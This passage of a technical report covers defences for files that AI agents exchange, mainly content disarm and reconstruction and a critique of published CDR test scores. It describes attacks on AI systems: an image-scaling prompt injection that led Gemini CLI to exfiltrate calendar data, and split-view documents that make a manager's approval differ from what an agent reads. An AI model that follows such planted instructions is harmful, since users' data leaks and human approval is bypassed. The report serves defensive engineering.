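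Anthropic documents a similar limit in Claude's chat, which analyses both text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages but only the text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages. Testing a service with a short file may therefore give a misleading impression of how it handles a long one, such as an annual report.

A company can avoid depending on such limits by converting the pages to images itself and sending the model only those images. Sending the PDF and asking for high image detail isn't enough with OpenAI's API, because the API also gives the model the extracted text. Li estimates that having a vision model read the pages costs roughly 100 times as much as extracting the text.

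Reading from images introduces its own errors. DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* reports that every conversion tool it tested that relied on a language model tended to edit while transcribing, for example by correcting a typing error or replacing a word with a synonym. Such changes could be serious in a contract or a list of part numbers. Conventional OCR also makes mistakes, but it is less likely to replace a word with a plausible alternative. For important figures, it seems safer to compare the image reading with the extracted text and send any disagreement to a person.

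For Office files, Li proposes working out the visible content without rendering the page. A tool called Prism applies the file format's own rules for number formats and hidden text, which takes about half a millisecond per document. It uses several rendering programs only where the Office standard doesn't specify the appearance, as with the reading order of text boxes.

### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

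An image can look different to a person and a model, because many AI systems shrink large pictures before the model processes them. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated this with pictures that looked harmless at full size but contained readable instructions once shrunk. The software calculates each new pixel from a small group of old ones and gives some more weight than others, so a pattern that a person doesn't notice in the large picture can dominate the small one.

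In the main demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, which showed no preview of the reduced version. The agent followed the instructions that appeared there and used a connected automation service to send data from the user's Google Calendar to an outside email address. It didn't ask for confirmation because the default configuration for that service approved every action automatically. The technique also worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant and the AI product Genspark, among others. In Google's Vertex AI Studio, the screen showed the full-size picture while the model received the reduced version.

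Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and to show users exactly what the model receives if they must convert an upload. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) extends this research to agents that browse the web.

The same advice applies to PDF pages rendered as images. Google's API, for example, scales down any page larger than 3,072 by 3,072 pixels. A company that renders its own pages should choose a size that the service won't change, and keep the images so that someone can later check what the model received.

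### What a manager's approval covers

Suppose the manager finds the figures in the PDF report from the sales archive correct and approves it, and a second agent then reads the same file to calculate bonuses. The manager approved the displayed page, but the agent works from the extracted text. If the report is a split-view document, the manager could have read every word carefully without seeing the figure that determines the payments. As in the Dalí attack, a digital signature wouldn't help, because the displayed page and the extracted text come from the same signed bytes.

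Li considers the risk greatest when the person who inspects a file is not the one who acts on the model's output. Someone checking the bonuses against the report might notice a figure that isn't in it. An omission is harder to catch, because every sentence in the model's answer can be true. In one of Li's tests, several systems' answers omitted the maximum safe pressure given in a manual's footer.

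A manager's approval is more useful if it covers the same content that the next agent will use. A gateway could extract the text or render the pages once, show the result to the manager, and pass that same result to the second agent instead of the PDF. But few managers will read forty pages of extracted text. For a payment or a contract, it is more realistic to have the manager confirm the specific values the agent will use, such as the amount and the recipient, just before it acts.

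## How content disarm and reconstruction works

If a gateway extracts a report's content once and gives the result to both a manager and a second agent, they can rely on the same report. Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) does this for whole files. The gateway rebuilds each file, and every recipient gets the rebuilt version.

### From the delivered file to the new one

A CDR product first has to identify the file's format. Because it must parse the whole file anyway, it can use a stricter test than checking the extension or the opening bytes. Everfox, which sells CDR equipment to governments and businesses, identifies a file's format by parsing it successfully. According to Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), its appliance runs the parser for the file's designated type and blocks any file that none of the configured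 parsers can read. This approach also neutralises many polyglot files, which are valid in more than one format, without detecting them. If a file is both a JPEG and a Java archive and the gateway expects a JPEG, the JPEG parser reads only the picture, and the Java part disappears as long as the new file contains only what the parser read.

The parser handles bytes that an attacker may have chosen, so it should run in isolation, with no network access and no credentials. Everfox's appliance can start a separate process for each item, so a file that corrupts the parser's memory does not affect the next item.

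Embedded files go through the same steps. Glasswall, another CDR vendor, builds a tree of the file's parts, expands any compressed ones and handles a JPEG inside a Word document as a separate JPEG. Everfox removes any embedded item that its software cannot extract. The gateway also needs limits on nesting depth and total size, or a ZIP bomb could exhaust its resources. Encoded text can also hide content. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives the example of a message field containing base64, which represents binary data as ordinary characters. Its *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)* recommends decoding such a field and checking what is inside, because checking the characters alone reveals very little.

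Next, the product selects what to keep. Glasswall lets an administrator choose one of three outcomes for each kind of element: keep it, leave it out of the new file, or refuse the whole document. A company might keep ordinary text, leave out hyperlinks and refuse any document that contains a macro. The software should treat any element it doesn't recognise as unapproved.

The software then writes the new file. Glasswall leaves out caches, partly saved versions and blocks of data that nothing in the file refers to. It also tries to repair parts that break the format's rules, sometimes by inserting default values, and rejects the file if the repair fails. Repair is useful for customers' documents, which may come from old or faulty programs. It is harder to justify for an agent's files, because repairing an ambiguous file means guessing what it was supposed to contain, and the agent can easily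 write the file again.

The new file also needs checking, because removing parts can leave broken references, such as a button whose macro is gone. Glasswall checks how the parts relate and repairs broken references before it writes the file. A company could also open the finished file with a strict parser and reject it if any unapproved element remains, which would catch some mistakes made by the software that wrote it.

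Finally, the gateway delivers the new file and withholds the original. *Content Disarm and Reconstruction* (Austin, 2025), an introduction from the security company Nexor, describes keeping the original in quarantine so that investigators can examine it. Withholding the original matters most when rebuilding fails. If the gateway forwards the original in that case, an attacker only needs to send a file that the software cannot rebuild, much as attackers have used files that Picklescan could not read. The agent must also have no other way to pass the original to the manager, such as including a link in its note to the file on a shared drive.

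Because the gateway writes the new file, it can also set the file's name, extension and media type. The recipient then no longer has to rely on the sender to identify the file type.

### Three kinds of CDR

Vendors use the name CDR for products that differ greatly in how much of the original reaches the recipient.

The weakest products remove listed dangerous parts, such as macros and scripts, and leave everything else unchanged. The recipient has to trust that the list is complete and that the software finds every listed part. Microsoft's filter for Copilot failed this way when it removed image elements but left style rules that could also fetch content. Simon Wiseman, Everfox's chief technology officer, points out in *Delivering the CDR Promise* that the harmful code may not be in the file at all. The file may contain only a link, or the identifier of a service already on the victim's computer,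 which the application follows when it opens the file. Removing pieces from a complicated file can also break it.

A stronger product rebuilds the file to its format's specification. The *Content Rebuild* entry in MITRE D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive techniques, describes this as a way to remove components that nothing in the file refers to. Rebuilding removes data hidden in padding or after the end of an image, and malformed structures that could exploit bugs in a parser. Glasswall, for example, compares a PDF's structures with the ISO 32000 standard.

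However, a file can follow its specification and still be unsafe. The PDF standard permits JavaScript, for example, so Glasswall also needs its settings for removing valid but unwanted elements. The method also relies on the recipient's application handling every valid file properly. Wiseman argues that specifications include many obscure options that nobody has fully tested. Valid but unusual data can therefore crash an application, and an attacker may be able to exploit the crash to do more harm.

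The strongest of the three kinds extracts the information from a file and builds a new file from it. The software describes the document's text, figures, pictures and layout in a simple intermediate form, discards all the original data and writes a new document using only common features of the format. Anything the intermediate form cannot represent is lost. The recipient has to trust the writing software and its designers' choice of what counts as information.

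| Kind of CDR | What survives from the original | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Removing listed parts | Everything not on the list, as the sender wrote it | The list, and the software's ability to find each item on it |
| Rebuilding to the specification | Every valid element that the settings allow | The specification, the settings and the reader's handling of rare features |
| Extracting and building | Text, figures, pictures and layout, in new structures | The intermediate form and the software that writes the new file |

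Everfox sells the third kind, so its criticism of the others is not neutral. A buyer can still check the difference by asking which of the sender's original bytes, if any, can reach the recipient.

A split-view document can survive all three. An Excel number format that shows 1,000,000 as 1,000 is valid and often useful, so a rebuilt workbook will normally keep both the stored value and the format. To remove the mismatch between the stored and displayed values, a tool has to determine what a person sees. Li's tool Prism does this for Office files, but it works only if everything the model learns from the document passes through Prism, so the protection fails if the agent can also open the original workbook.

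### An image decoded and written again

A JPEG photograph contains compressed colour values for its pixels, together with other data such as the camera's settings, the date and sometimes comments. *Open Image Content Disarm And Reconstruction* (Belkind, Dubin and Dvir, 2023) describes a system that decodes the picture into a grid of red, green and blue values and writes a new JPEG from that grid alone. The new file has a new header and contains nothing the sender put in the comments, the descriptive fields or the space after the end of the picture. In one real case, attackers hid code in the fields for the artist's name and the image's description. An image viewer ignores code there, but other software might run it.

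The decoder has to read the hostile file before any of this happens. Abnormal values for a picture's height and width have caused errors in image software, so the system rejects files with more than 30 million pixels. It also rejects files that its image library cannot read, such as a script that merely begins like a JPEG.

Rewriting the picture doesn't necessarily remove data hidden in its pixels. Steganography, the practice of hiding information inside other information, can store a message in colour changes too small for people to notice. Belkind and colleagues therefore shrink the picture to 97% of its size and enlarge it again, blur it slightly and sharpen it, and convert it from JPEG to PNG and back. They found that direct JPEG-to-JPEG conversion and conversion through SVG sometimes left the hidden data intact.

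These extra steps matter little to a manager who only wants to view a chart, because data hidden in the pixels does nothing until another program decodes it. They are more useful to a company that worries about staff or malware smuggling information out in pictures.

Rebuilding an ordinary chart slightly softens its lines. Photographs can lose more, including the date and location, which may be evidence. Many phones also record the picture's orientation in its metadata, so a careless rebuild can turn it sideways. The rebuild keeps any words in the picture, including instructions addressed to an agent that reads it.

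Koch and colleagues turned to the same approach for polyglots after trying detection rules based on the comment markers in image files. Their tool, ImSan, handles about twenty image formats, all of which the Python library Pillow can read and write. They left other ways of defeating CDR, and commercial products, for later research.

ImSan doesn't handle SVG, which stores no pixels. A gateway can draw the chart from the sales archive as a PNG inside a sandbox, which removes any script but makes the chart blurry when somebody enlarges it. Or it can write a new SVG that contains only approved shapes, colours and text, which suits a chart that a colleague will edit.

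### A Word document with three active parts

Suppose the analyst agent delivers the quarterly report as a Word document. It contains a macro that updates the figures, an embedded Excel workbook that opens when the reader double-clicks a table, and a reference to a company template at a web address.

The macro is the easiest part to deal with. A product that removes listed items deletes the macro and the references to it, while a product that builds a new document never writes macros. Either way, the report keeps its text, tables and pictures but no longer updates automatically, and any button that started the macro stops working.

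The embedded workbook needs its own pass through CDR. The gateway can rebuild it without its macros and outside links and put it back, so the reader can still double-click the table. It can instead keep only the picture of the table that Word stores for display, which is safer, but the reader can no longer see the formulas or change an assumption. If the embedded object is a program or a script, the gateway has to remove it.

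The remote template is the most revealing of the three because the document itself contains no harmful code. Word takes styles and other settings from a template, which it can fetch from a web address when the document opens. If the template contains macros, they arrive after all checks on the document have finished, and they may run if the manager's settings allow it. An allowlist that allows ordinary .docx files but blocks the macro-enabled .docm type doesn't stop this.

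A product that removes listed parts catches the template reference only if its developers listed it. Rebuilding to the specification may preserve the reference, because the specification allows a document to have a template, so the administrator has to exclude it in the settings. A product that builds a fresh document can use its own default template without copying the address. The report normally looks the same afterwards, because Word stores the styles in use inside the document, but it no longer receives changes to the company's styles and loses any tools that the template provided.

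A rebuilt document can still exploit a flaw in the program that reads it. Its pictures, text and tables have new structures around them, but their contents still come from the sender. An embedded font, for example, is a complicated file in its own right, and the program must parse it to draw the page. If the gateway copies the font, a valid but unusual one might trigger an error in the program. Replacing it with a standard font removes this risk but changes the line breaks and perhaps the page numbers.

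*Content Disarm and Reconstruction of Microsoft Office OLE files* (2024) addresses this problem for the older Word, Excel and PowerPoint formats by automatically turning rules for detecting known attacks into rules for removing them. This works once defenders have described an attack, but it gives up the main advantage of CDR, that nobody needs to know the attack beforehand. Belkind and colleagues note that CDR in general has the same weakness, because an attack may still succeed if it uses a route the developers didn't know about. The usual remedies are to write new files with few features, keep the manager's software up to date and flatten documents from the riskiest sources.

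### Signatures and lost evidence

After the gateway has rewritten the report, the report's digital signature no longer verifies, as with a repacked archive. The gateway can check the signature on the original, record the result and sign the new file itself. The manager then has to trust the gateway's statement about who signed the original. Everfox describes a similar arrangement for email leaving a protected network, where its software checks the sender's signature and removes it before release.

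For a contract, this may not be enough, because a court may want the document the parties signed. The company should keep that original in the quarantine store and give staff a rebuilt copy to read. For reports that agents write, it is simpler to have the gateway rebuild the file before the manager approves and signs it.

CDR also reduces what a company learns about its attackers. A detection scanner reports that somebody sent a known piece of malware, whereas CDR removes malicious and harmless macros in the same way. Quarantined originals and error logs help recover some of this information. Everfox, for example, logs cases where its software cannot extract or build a file as expected, since such failures could indicate an attack.

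### When the attacker's target is the rebuilder

A CDR product parses hostile files in many formats, which makes it an attractive target. Wiseman concedes that the problem gets worse as products improve, because each extra format and each deeper level of inspection adds complicated code. An attacker who compromised the gateway might read every file that the company's agents exchange, and could put harmful content into the rebuilt files.

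The best defence is to assume that the parser will eventually fail and to limit what an attacker gains when it does. Everfox separates extraction, which has to handle the sender's data, from building, which reads only the simple intermediate form. An attacker who takes over the extraction software still has to get something harmful through that form. Well-known tools and government guidance use the same separation, often with an even simpler intermediate form.

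### Dangerzone

The best-known tool for flattening office documents is Dangerzone, a free program. The journalist and software developer Micah Lee created it for reporters, who often have to open documents from strangers. Freedom of the Press Foundation, the non-profit that now maintains the program, lists more than 20 supported file types on its *Dangerzone* home page, including PDFs, office documents and common images.

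Inside a sandbox, Dangerzone converts the document to a PDF if necessary, then renders each page as raw pixel data, a long list of colour values. It then builds a new PDF from those values outside the sandbox. Dangerzone can also use OCR to make the new PDF searchable, according to the Eclectic Light Company's *How to open a suspicious document or app* (2026). Lee compares the process to printing a document and scanning it again, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Making electronic documents safer to work with*.

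Converting the document to pixels provides most of the protection, because a list of colours has no scripts, links, fonts or embedded files, and the program that receives it needs hardly any parsing code. Dangerzone's developers assume that determined attackers will find a flaw in the software that opens the original, such as the office suite LibreOffice. The sandbox therefore has no network access, so the attacker's code cannot send the document anywhere (Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot, 2024, *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone*). An attacker who controlled the converter could still make it draw a false page, but the recipient would get only a misleading picture.

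Dangerzone originally isolated the converter in a Linux container, which separates a program from the rest of the computer but still lets it send requests to the operating system's core, the kernel. A flaw in the kernel could have let an attacker escape the container. Since version 0.7.0, Dangerzone has run the converter in a second container inside the first, under gVisor, a security layer from Google that handles most of those requests itself. The inner container cannot change its own system files, and neither container has access to the user's folders.

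Métaireau and colleagues still regard a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated inside another, as the gold standard. Dangerzone's developers had tried virtual machines but found them too hard to maintain on several operating systems. On Windows and macOS, however, Dangerzone's containers run inside a virtual machine because the Docker software they use there needs one.

Flattening also removes most differences between what people see and what models read, because any searchable text in the new PDF comes from OCR on the rendered page.

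Li points out that rendering programs can interpret the same Office file differently, so a single rendering preserves only one program's interpretation. If LibreOffice orders two text boxes differently from Word, the new PDF keeps LibreOffice's order. Everyone who opens the PDF then sees the same page, which is an improvement, but it may not be the page the document's author saw.

Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone for Journalists* warns that Dangerzone cannot show whether a file is safe and only creates a safe copy. The copy also loses formulas, tracked changes and editable text, so a manager who received a flattened workbook would probably ask for the original.

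### The NCSC's pattern for importing data

The NCSC designed its data import pattern for organisations that must bring files from an untrusted network into a protected one. Everfox and Glasswall both describe the pattern's three main parts in their product literature.

In the first part, transformation, software on the untrusted side converts a complicated file such as a PDF into a simple format that another program can check. Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems* gives XML as an example of such a format. The dangerous parsing therefore happens outside the protected network, where a successful attack does less damage.

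The second part is a protocol break. The system ends the outside connection, carries only the extracted data across a very simple link and starts a new connection on the protected side. This stops attacks on the network software on the protected side, because none of the sender's network messages reach it. Everfox uses separate one-way links for incoming and outgoing data, which also makes it harder for an attacker inside to communicate with the outside.

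The third part is verification, which covers both form and meaning. Becrypt (2026), another vendor, describes a product that first checks in hardware that a message is well-formed XML. A later stage checks that the contents make sense for the application that will receive them. For example, a well-formed message could order minus 40 boxes of paper, and only the second check would catch the error.

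In Everfox's appliance, a specially configured chip verifies the simple data as it crosses to the protected side, where a server then builds the new file. The chip's task is narrow enough to perform without ordinary software, so an attacker has no software flaw to exploit there.

The NCSC is now replacing this pattern. It published new guidance in May 2026, and Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that new patterns will gradually replace the original import and export ones. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) treats cross-domain security as the design of a whole data flow, whereas many organisations had thought of it as a single box between two networks. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports six new design principles and says that template patterns will follow.

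The reasoning behind the old pattern still applies. In its 2026 advice on industrial control systems, the NCSC considers it insufficient for this kind of protection to use a one-way link followed by software parsing on the protected side. It expects hardware to at least verify the structure of untrusted content, to reduce the risk from flaws in the parsing software.

Special hardware makes sense for a power station or a ministry, and the NCSC aims its new guidance at organisations that expect targeted attacks with serious consequences. A company protecting its sales reports can use the same design in software. One isolated process converts the file into a simple form, a small program checks that form, and a third program writes the new file.

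### Model weights without pickle

The same method works for the forecasting model that an agent saves with pickle. Converting the file to safetensors extracts the weights and builds a new file from them.

Data that follows all of a format's rules can still be unsafe. For this reason, *MID-077* in MITRE EMB3D, a catalogue of threats to embedded devices and the defences against them, recommends simpler formats for stored objects.

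A safetensors file is much easier to verify, and a checker can do it without running any code from the file. The list at the start of the file gives the name, number type, dimensions and position of each block of weights. A table of 1,000 by 2,000 four-byte numbers must occupy exactly 8 million bytes, so the checker can compare the list with the file's actual size. The format also forbids gaps between blocks, which leaves no spare space for a second file.

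The weights come without code, so the recipient needs its own copy of the program that defines the network. The conversion also doesn't check how the model behaves. Weights designed to produce wrong forecasts for one region would pass all these checks.

The conversion works because a pickle file of weights is data in a format that also allows code. No such conversion exists for the Python script in the sales archive. Belkind and colleagues state that CDR is unsuitable for programs and scripts, because removing the parts an attacker could use would break the software.

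### Messages with a fixed schema

Agents also send each other short messages, which are easier to control than files because a company can set out the permitted fields and values in advance in a formal description called a schema. For the sales figures, the schema might allow a region from a fixed list, a quarter, a currency code and an amount between zero and an upper limit. The gateway refuses a message with any other field.

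The NCSC recommends this "known good" approach at the boundaries between systems, where only data with the expected structure and values may pass. The gateway should then write a new message from the values it has checked, as it would with a file. It refuses any message that gives two values for "amount" and writes each field of a valid message only once, so the approval agent and the payment system cannot read different amounts.

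The checking code can contain errors too, even when the messages look simple. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, guidance from the US defence research agency DARPA, Bratus recommends writing a formal model of the format and generating the checking code from it. Hand-written checks tend to miss relationships between fields, such as whether the regional amounts add up to the total. Generated code can check every relationship in the model, but not those the designers forgot to include.

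A fixed schema prevents an agent from reporting anything the schema's designers did not expect. If the analyst agent notices that one region has counted its sales twice, it may have no field in which to report this. A short list of codes for common problems helps, and the agent can use one of them to ask a person to look at the figures.

A free-text comment field would be more convenient but would let the sending agent write anything, including instructions to the receiving agent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends reducing documents to minimal text and describes the method as mature, but notes that it does not stop instructions written in plain language. For messages that trigger a payment, the gateway can send the comment only to the manager and leave it out of the new message.

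## What tests of CDR have measured

A test of a CDR product has to measure both whether anything harmful survives the rebuilding and whether the new file is still useful. A gateway could remove every attack by replacing each file with a blank page, or achieve perfect fidelity by changing nothing. Most published results come from companies that sell CDR or from laboratories that tested a single product, and nearly all of them are 100%.

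### Three laboratory tests of one product

Deep CDR, from the Florida security company OPSWAT, has more published tests than any other CDR product. SE Labs' *Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR)* (2023) describes the first of three laboratory tests, and OPSWAT (2024) gives the scores. SecureIQLab's *2024 Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR) Validation Report* (2024) covers the second. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, ran the third, and OPSWAT (2026) announced the result in September.

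| Laboratory | Test files | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| SE Labs, 2023 | Office documents, web pages, archives, images and Windows shortcuts, carrying malware that would give the testers remote access | The threat is gone, and the useful components remain |
| SecureIQLab, 2024 | Twelve categories, including PDF, six Office formats, polyglots and ZIP bombs | All potentially harmful content is gone, and the file is usable |
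| AV-Comparatives, 2026 | More than 300 cases in about 50 formats, including macros, embedded programs and nested archives | Pass or fail for each case, with the file still usable |

Deep CDR scored 100% on every measure in all three tests. OPSWAT's announcements don't state who paid for the tests, and SecureIQLab names no sponsor. The head of SE Labs commended OPSWAT for submitting its product, so the vendor at least chose to take part. Vendors rarely advertise bad results, and buyers can't use a test of one product to compare it with others.

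Two of the three also omit the number of files tested. SecureIQLab reports percentages by file type and attack type without giving the number of files behind any of them, so a score of 100% for polyglots could be based on five files or five hundred. OPSWAT's announcement of the SE Labs result doesn't give the number of files either.

SecureIQLab explains that a CDR failure "can only be determined within the context of policy", meaning the settings the customer has chosen. If the settings remove macros, a workbook that no longer updates itself counts as a success, and if they allow signed macros, so does a workbook that still contains one. This is a reasonable way to test whether software follows its settings, but a company with looser settings can't assume the same score applies to it. The AV-Comparatives result has a similar limit, since OPSWAT states that the product passed every case "under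 the tested configuration".

The usability scores are harder to interpret because the report doesn't define usability. SecureIQLab scores ZIP bombs and HTML applications, which are small Windows programs written as web pages, as 100% usable after sanitisation. It is unclear what a usable ZIP bomb would be, and an HTML application has little left to use once its scripts are gone. SecureIQLab also tested harmless files in only five categories, although harmless files are most of what a company's gateway handles.

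AV-Comparatives' test appears to be the most thorough. According to OPSWAT's *Deep CDR™ Technology Stops 100% of Threats*, the laboratory designed its own method and checked that rebuilt files kept their layout, formatting, tables and formulas. The cases included exploits for previously unknown flaws and malicious content that testers had produced with AI's help. However, the test covered only about 50 of the 200 or more formats that OPSWAT supports, and the headline number doesn't show whether it included the SVG charts, notebooks and Markdown notes that agents often produce.

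### Millions of known viruses

CDR vendors have also run much larger tests on collections of known malware. Glasswall advertises that its software neutralised 100% of 8.27 million malicious files in "objective testing", but it doesn't name the tester or define "neutralised" on its home page.

Deep Secure's *Testing the Efficacy of Content Threat Removal* (2019) describes a test of an extract-and-build product that the company sold. In 2018 Deep Secure ran more than 30 million samples from a public virus collection through the product, scanning each file with commercial antivirus software before and after conversion. The paper reports that no malware got through.

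Most of that success came from refusing files. About two thirds of the samples were programs and scripts, which the product always blocks. For this test, Deep Secure also blocked archives, HTML and XML, although the product can convert some of them. The product rebuilt only 310,759 images, 156,369 PDFs and 43,767 Office documents, which together make up less than 2% of the collection. Blocking the rest was safe, but a competent file type check could have blocked most of those files without CDR.

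The antivirus scan was also a weak test of the rebuilt files. Deep Secure admits that the scanner failed to recognise some of the original samples as malware, perhaps because its makers had dropped the signatures of old viruses. If a scanner misses the malware in the original file, a clean result for the rebuilt file doesn't show that CDR removed it. CDR vendors also sell their products largely on the argument that scanners miss new attacks, which makes a scanner an awkward way to show that CDR has worked.

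### A test with failures

Deep Secure's paper also reports a test by the engineering arm of an unnamed national government agency. The engineers wrote new malware to test security products, and Deep Secure had not seen it beforehand. The test covered twelve formats, including PDF, Word, Excel, PowerPoint, common image types and plain text.

The product let no malicious content through in eleven of the formats, but 25% of the plain text files would have reached the recipient with their malicious content intact. These files contained scripts, so although the product correctly extracted the text and wrote it to a new text file, the text itself was malicious. Checking for unusual characters wouldn't have helped, because a script can consist entirely of ordinary ones.

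Deep Secure responded by converting text files to RTF, an older word-processing format. A script interpreter can't run the result because the file begins with formatting codes, but a person can still read the words in a word processor. The conversion would be much less convenient for agents in a software project, since a program that expects a plain table of values or a settings file would fail on the RTF version. Deep Secure's summary nevertheless describes the product as 100% effective against previously unseen malware, and a footnote limits another of its claims to "the specified file types".

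### The CISA pilot

The best-known government result comes from CISA. Its economist Olga Livingston and her colleague Thomas Ruoff presented it at the RSA Conference, a large security event, on 26 April 2023, according to CISA's agenda (2023). The detailed accounts of their findings come from a trade journalist and companies that sell CDR.

CISA ran two CDR pilots. TechTarget's *CISA aims to reduce email threats with serial CDR prototype* (2023) reports that the 2019 pilot, run with the Department of Homeland Security and the research organisation MITRE, processed more than 28,000 files and reduced risk by 93%. The 2021 pilot examined university students' and employees' email attachments, found risk indicators in 6% of the students' files and 7.9% of the employees' files, and reduced risk by 98%.

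In the pilots, each file went through three CDR products in a row, from Glasswall, OPSWAT and PuriFile. CISA scored the attachments before and after this processing with commercial static analysis, which examines a file without opening it, and commercial dynamic analysis, which opens the file in a sandbox and records what happens.

CISA probably used a static detection tool to measure the effect of CDR. Avigdor, in *Insights from CISA's Study on CDR*, explains that CISA scored the original attachments to establish a baseline and then ran the same analysis on the rebuilt files. The reduction of more than 98% reported in Sasa Software's *New study from CISA* is the fall in the static score. It is not the share of attacks that the products stopped, because an attachment can contain a risk indicator such as a macro without being malicious. Sasa Software's phrase "when compared to" a static detection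 tool could also suggest that CDR competed with the tool and stopped far more attacks, but that reading is less likely.

Scores in the dynamic analysis fell by much less, between 52% and 74% depending on the file type. The sandbox may have reacted to things that an ordinary document does when an application opens it, which cleaning would not remove, or some risky content may have survived all three products. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

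Static scores probably overstate how well CDR works, because static tools look for features such as macros and embedded objects, which are exactly what CDR removes. An attack that uses a feature neither method treats as dangerous could get through CDR without affecting the score.

Ruoff argued that CDR products work much better in a chain than alone. Avigdor, whose company Votiro sells a single CDR product, doubts that the chain was necessary, since a good product should already pass a safe file to the next one. The doubt is reasonable, because nobody can tell from the final score alone how much each product contributed. But different products make different mistakes, and a second one could remove something that the first one's developers overlooked. Each product may also remove something useful, and none of the three accounts includes a measurement of how usable the attachments were at the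 end.

Avigdor adds that CISA used a saved export of a mailbox, with common file types such as GIF, PDF and Office files, so the pilot didn't show how well the chain would work on a live stream of email.

### Academic systems

University researchers have published smaller tests but have generally explained their methods better. Ran Dubin of Ariel University in Israel developed systems for several document formats and measured the prevention rate and how closely each rebuilt file resembled the original. *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of RTF Files a Zero File Trust Methodology* (Dubin, 2023) describes DeepCDR, a system for RTF that is unrelated to OPSWAT's product. According to Belkind and colleagues, it prevented all the attacks in its test while keeping the documents highly similar to the originals. *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of Microsoft Office OLE files* applies the same two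 measures to the older Office formats.

Dubin's PDF system rebuilt 90% of the malicious files in its test and quarantined the other 10%, which were encrypted or had abnormal structures. Reporting the two figures separately is more useful than a single score of 100%, because a buyer can see how often the system could not rebuild a file. Quarantining an encrypted PDF is safe, but a company whose customers send encrypted contracts would need another way to receive them.

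Belkind and colleagues took a similar approach with JPEG pictures. Their system rejected 213 of 1,805 infected files from VirusTotal as corrupt and rebuilt the other 1,592. VirusTotal's scanners found no malware in the rebuilt files. The researchers also hid messages in more than 3,000 harmless photographs, rebuilt the photographs and tried to read the messages back. The table gives the results for the whole system, each of its steps alone, and Detox, an earlier method that alters a picture's colours.

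| Method | Infected files cleaned | Coarse hidden messages destroyed | Messages designed to survive resizing destroyed | Similarity to original (SSIM, maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.995 |
| Blurring and sharpening only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.975 |
| Converting to PNG and back only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.969 |
| Detox | 0% | 85.7% | 100% | 0.996 |
| Whole system | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.963 |

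Resizing and filtering removed none of the malware because they change only the picture's pixels, and the malware was elsewhere in the file. A method could therefore be very good at destroying hidden messages but useless against the most common attacks. Some of the perfect scores also came partly from tuning. The researchers chose to shrink pictures to 97% of their size after finding that shrinking them to 98% destroyed only 96% of the coarse messages.

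SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures. The researchers also measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which was about 33 decibels for the whole system. That is a typical error of roughly six steps on the usual colour scale of 0 to 255, which most people wouldn't notice in a photograph. Neither measure shows whether a person can still read the small labels on a chart.

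Koch and colleagues tested ImSan, their image-rebuilding tool, on 392 image polyglots drawn at random from their collection, and it disarmed all of them. Rules that searched for foreign content in images had found only 82% of such files. The researchers checked every rebuilt file by looking through its code, which is a much stronger test than a clean antivirus scan. They didn't test commercial CDR products or polyglots without an image part, or measure the quality of the rebuilt pictures.

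### What a perfect score shows

A perfect score on a limited number of cases leaves room for failures that the test happened to miss, and statistics can estimate how much room. Suppose that a product fails on a fraction p of hostile files. If the cases are independent, the probability that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a perfect score would occur only 5% of the time:

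(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 300 cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. AV-Comparatives' result is therefore consistent both with a product that never fails and with one that lets through one hostile file in a hundred.

The bound is much weaker for any single format. If AV-Comparatives divided its cases evenly, each format had about six. The exact formula then gives an upper bound of 39%, so a perfect overall score gives little assurance about any one format.

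Testing more files doesn't help if they are nearly the same. A hundred Word documents with different macros are effectively one case for a product that deletes every macro. Deep Secure's half a million rebuilt files would imply a failure rate of at most about six in a million, but that figure would be meaningless because many of the samples probably repeat the same few techniques and the results were checked with an unreliable scanner.

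The calculation also assumes that the cases are a random sample of the files that matter. ImSan comes closest to meeting this condition. Its 392 files give an upper bound of about 0.8% for the image polyglots in the Oak Ridge collection, but not for polyglots that an attacker makes by some other method. Nobody can draw a random sample of future attacks, including a laboratory that selects its own cases.

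### Attackers who adapt

A real attacker can keep trying until something works. If a product fails on 1% of hostile files, an attacker who sends 300 sufficiently different ones has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who can get a copy of the product can test files privately and send only one that survives. In its account of the AV-Comparatives test, OPSWAT mentions content that testers produced with AI but doesn't say whether they studied the rebuilt files and revised their attacks in response.

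Belkind and colleagues ran a small test of their own system using messages designed to survive resizing, which blends neighbouring pixels. They wrote a tool that spreads each piece of a message over a block of identical pixels. The messages survived resizing every time, even when the picture shrank to half its size, but the whole system still destroyed them because its other steps don't depend on resizing. The researchers didn't try to design a message that would survive every step.

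Independent researchers seem to have published few, if any, bypasses of commercial CDR products, so there is little record of how vendors respond to them. This may partly be because the products work well, but it may also be because outsiders have rarely tried to bypass them. By contrast, browser sanitisers have a long public record of bypasses and fixes, largely because anyone can download and test them.

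A company can measure fidelity more reliably than security, because its own files, unlike attacks, don't adapt to the test. It could pass a random sample of 300 of its agents' recent reports, workbooks and charts through the gateway, then compare the text, recalculated totals and appearance of each page before and after. If none of the 300 is damaged, the 3/n rule suggests that the gateway damages fewer than 1% of such files. The company would need to repeat the test after changing the gateway's settings or asking its agents for a new kind of file.

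## Text that gives orders to the agent reading it

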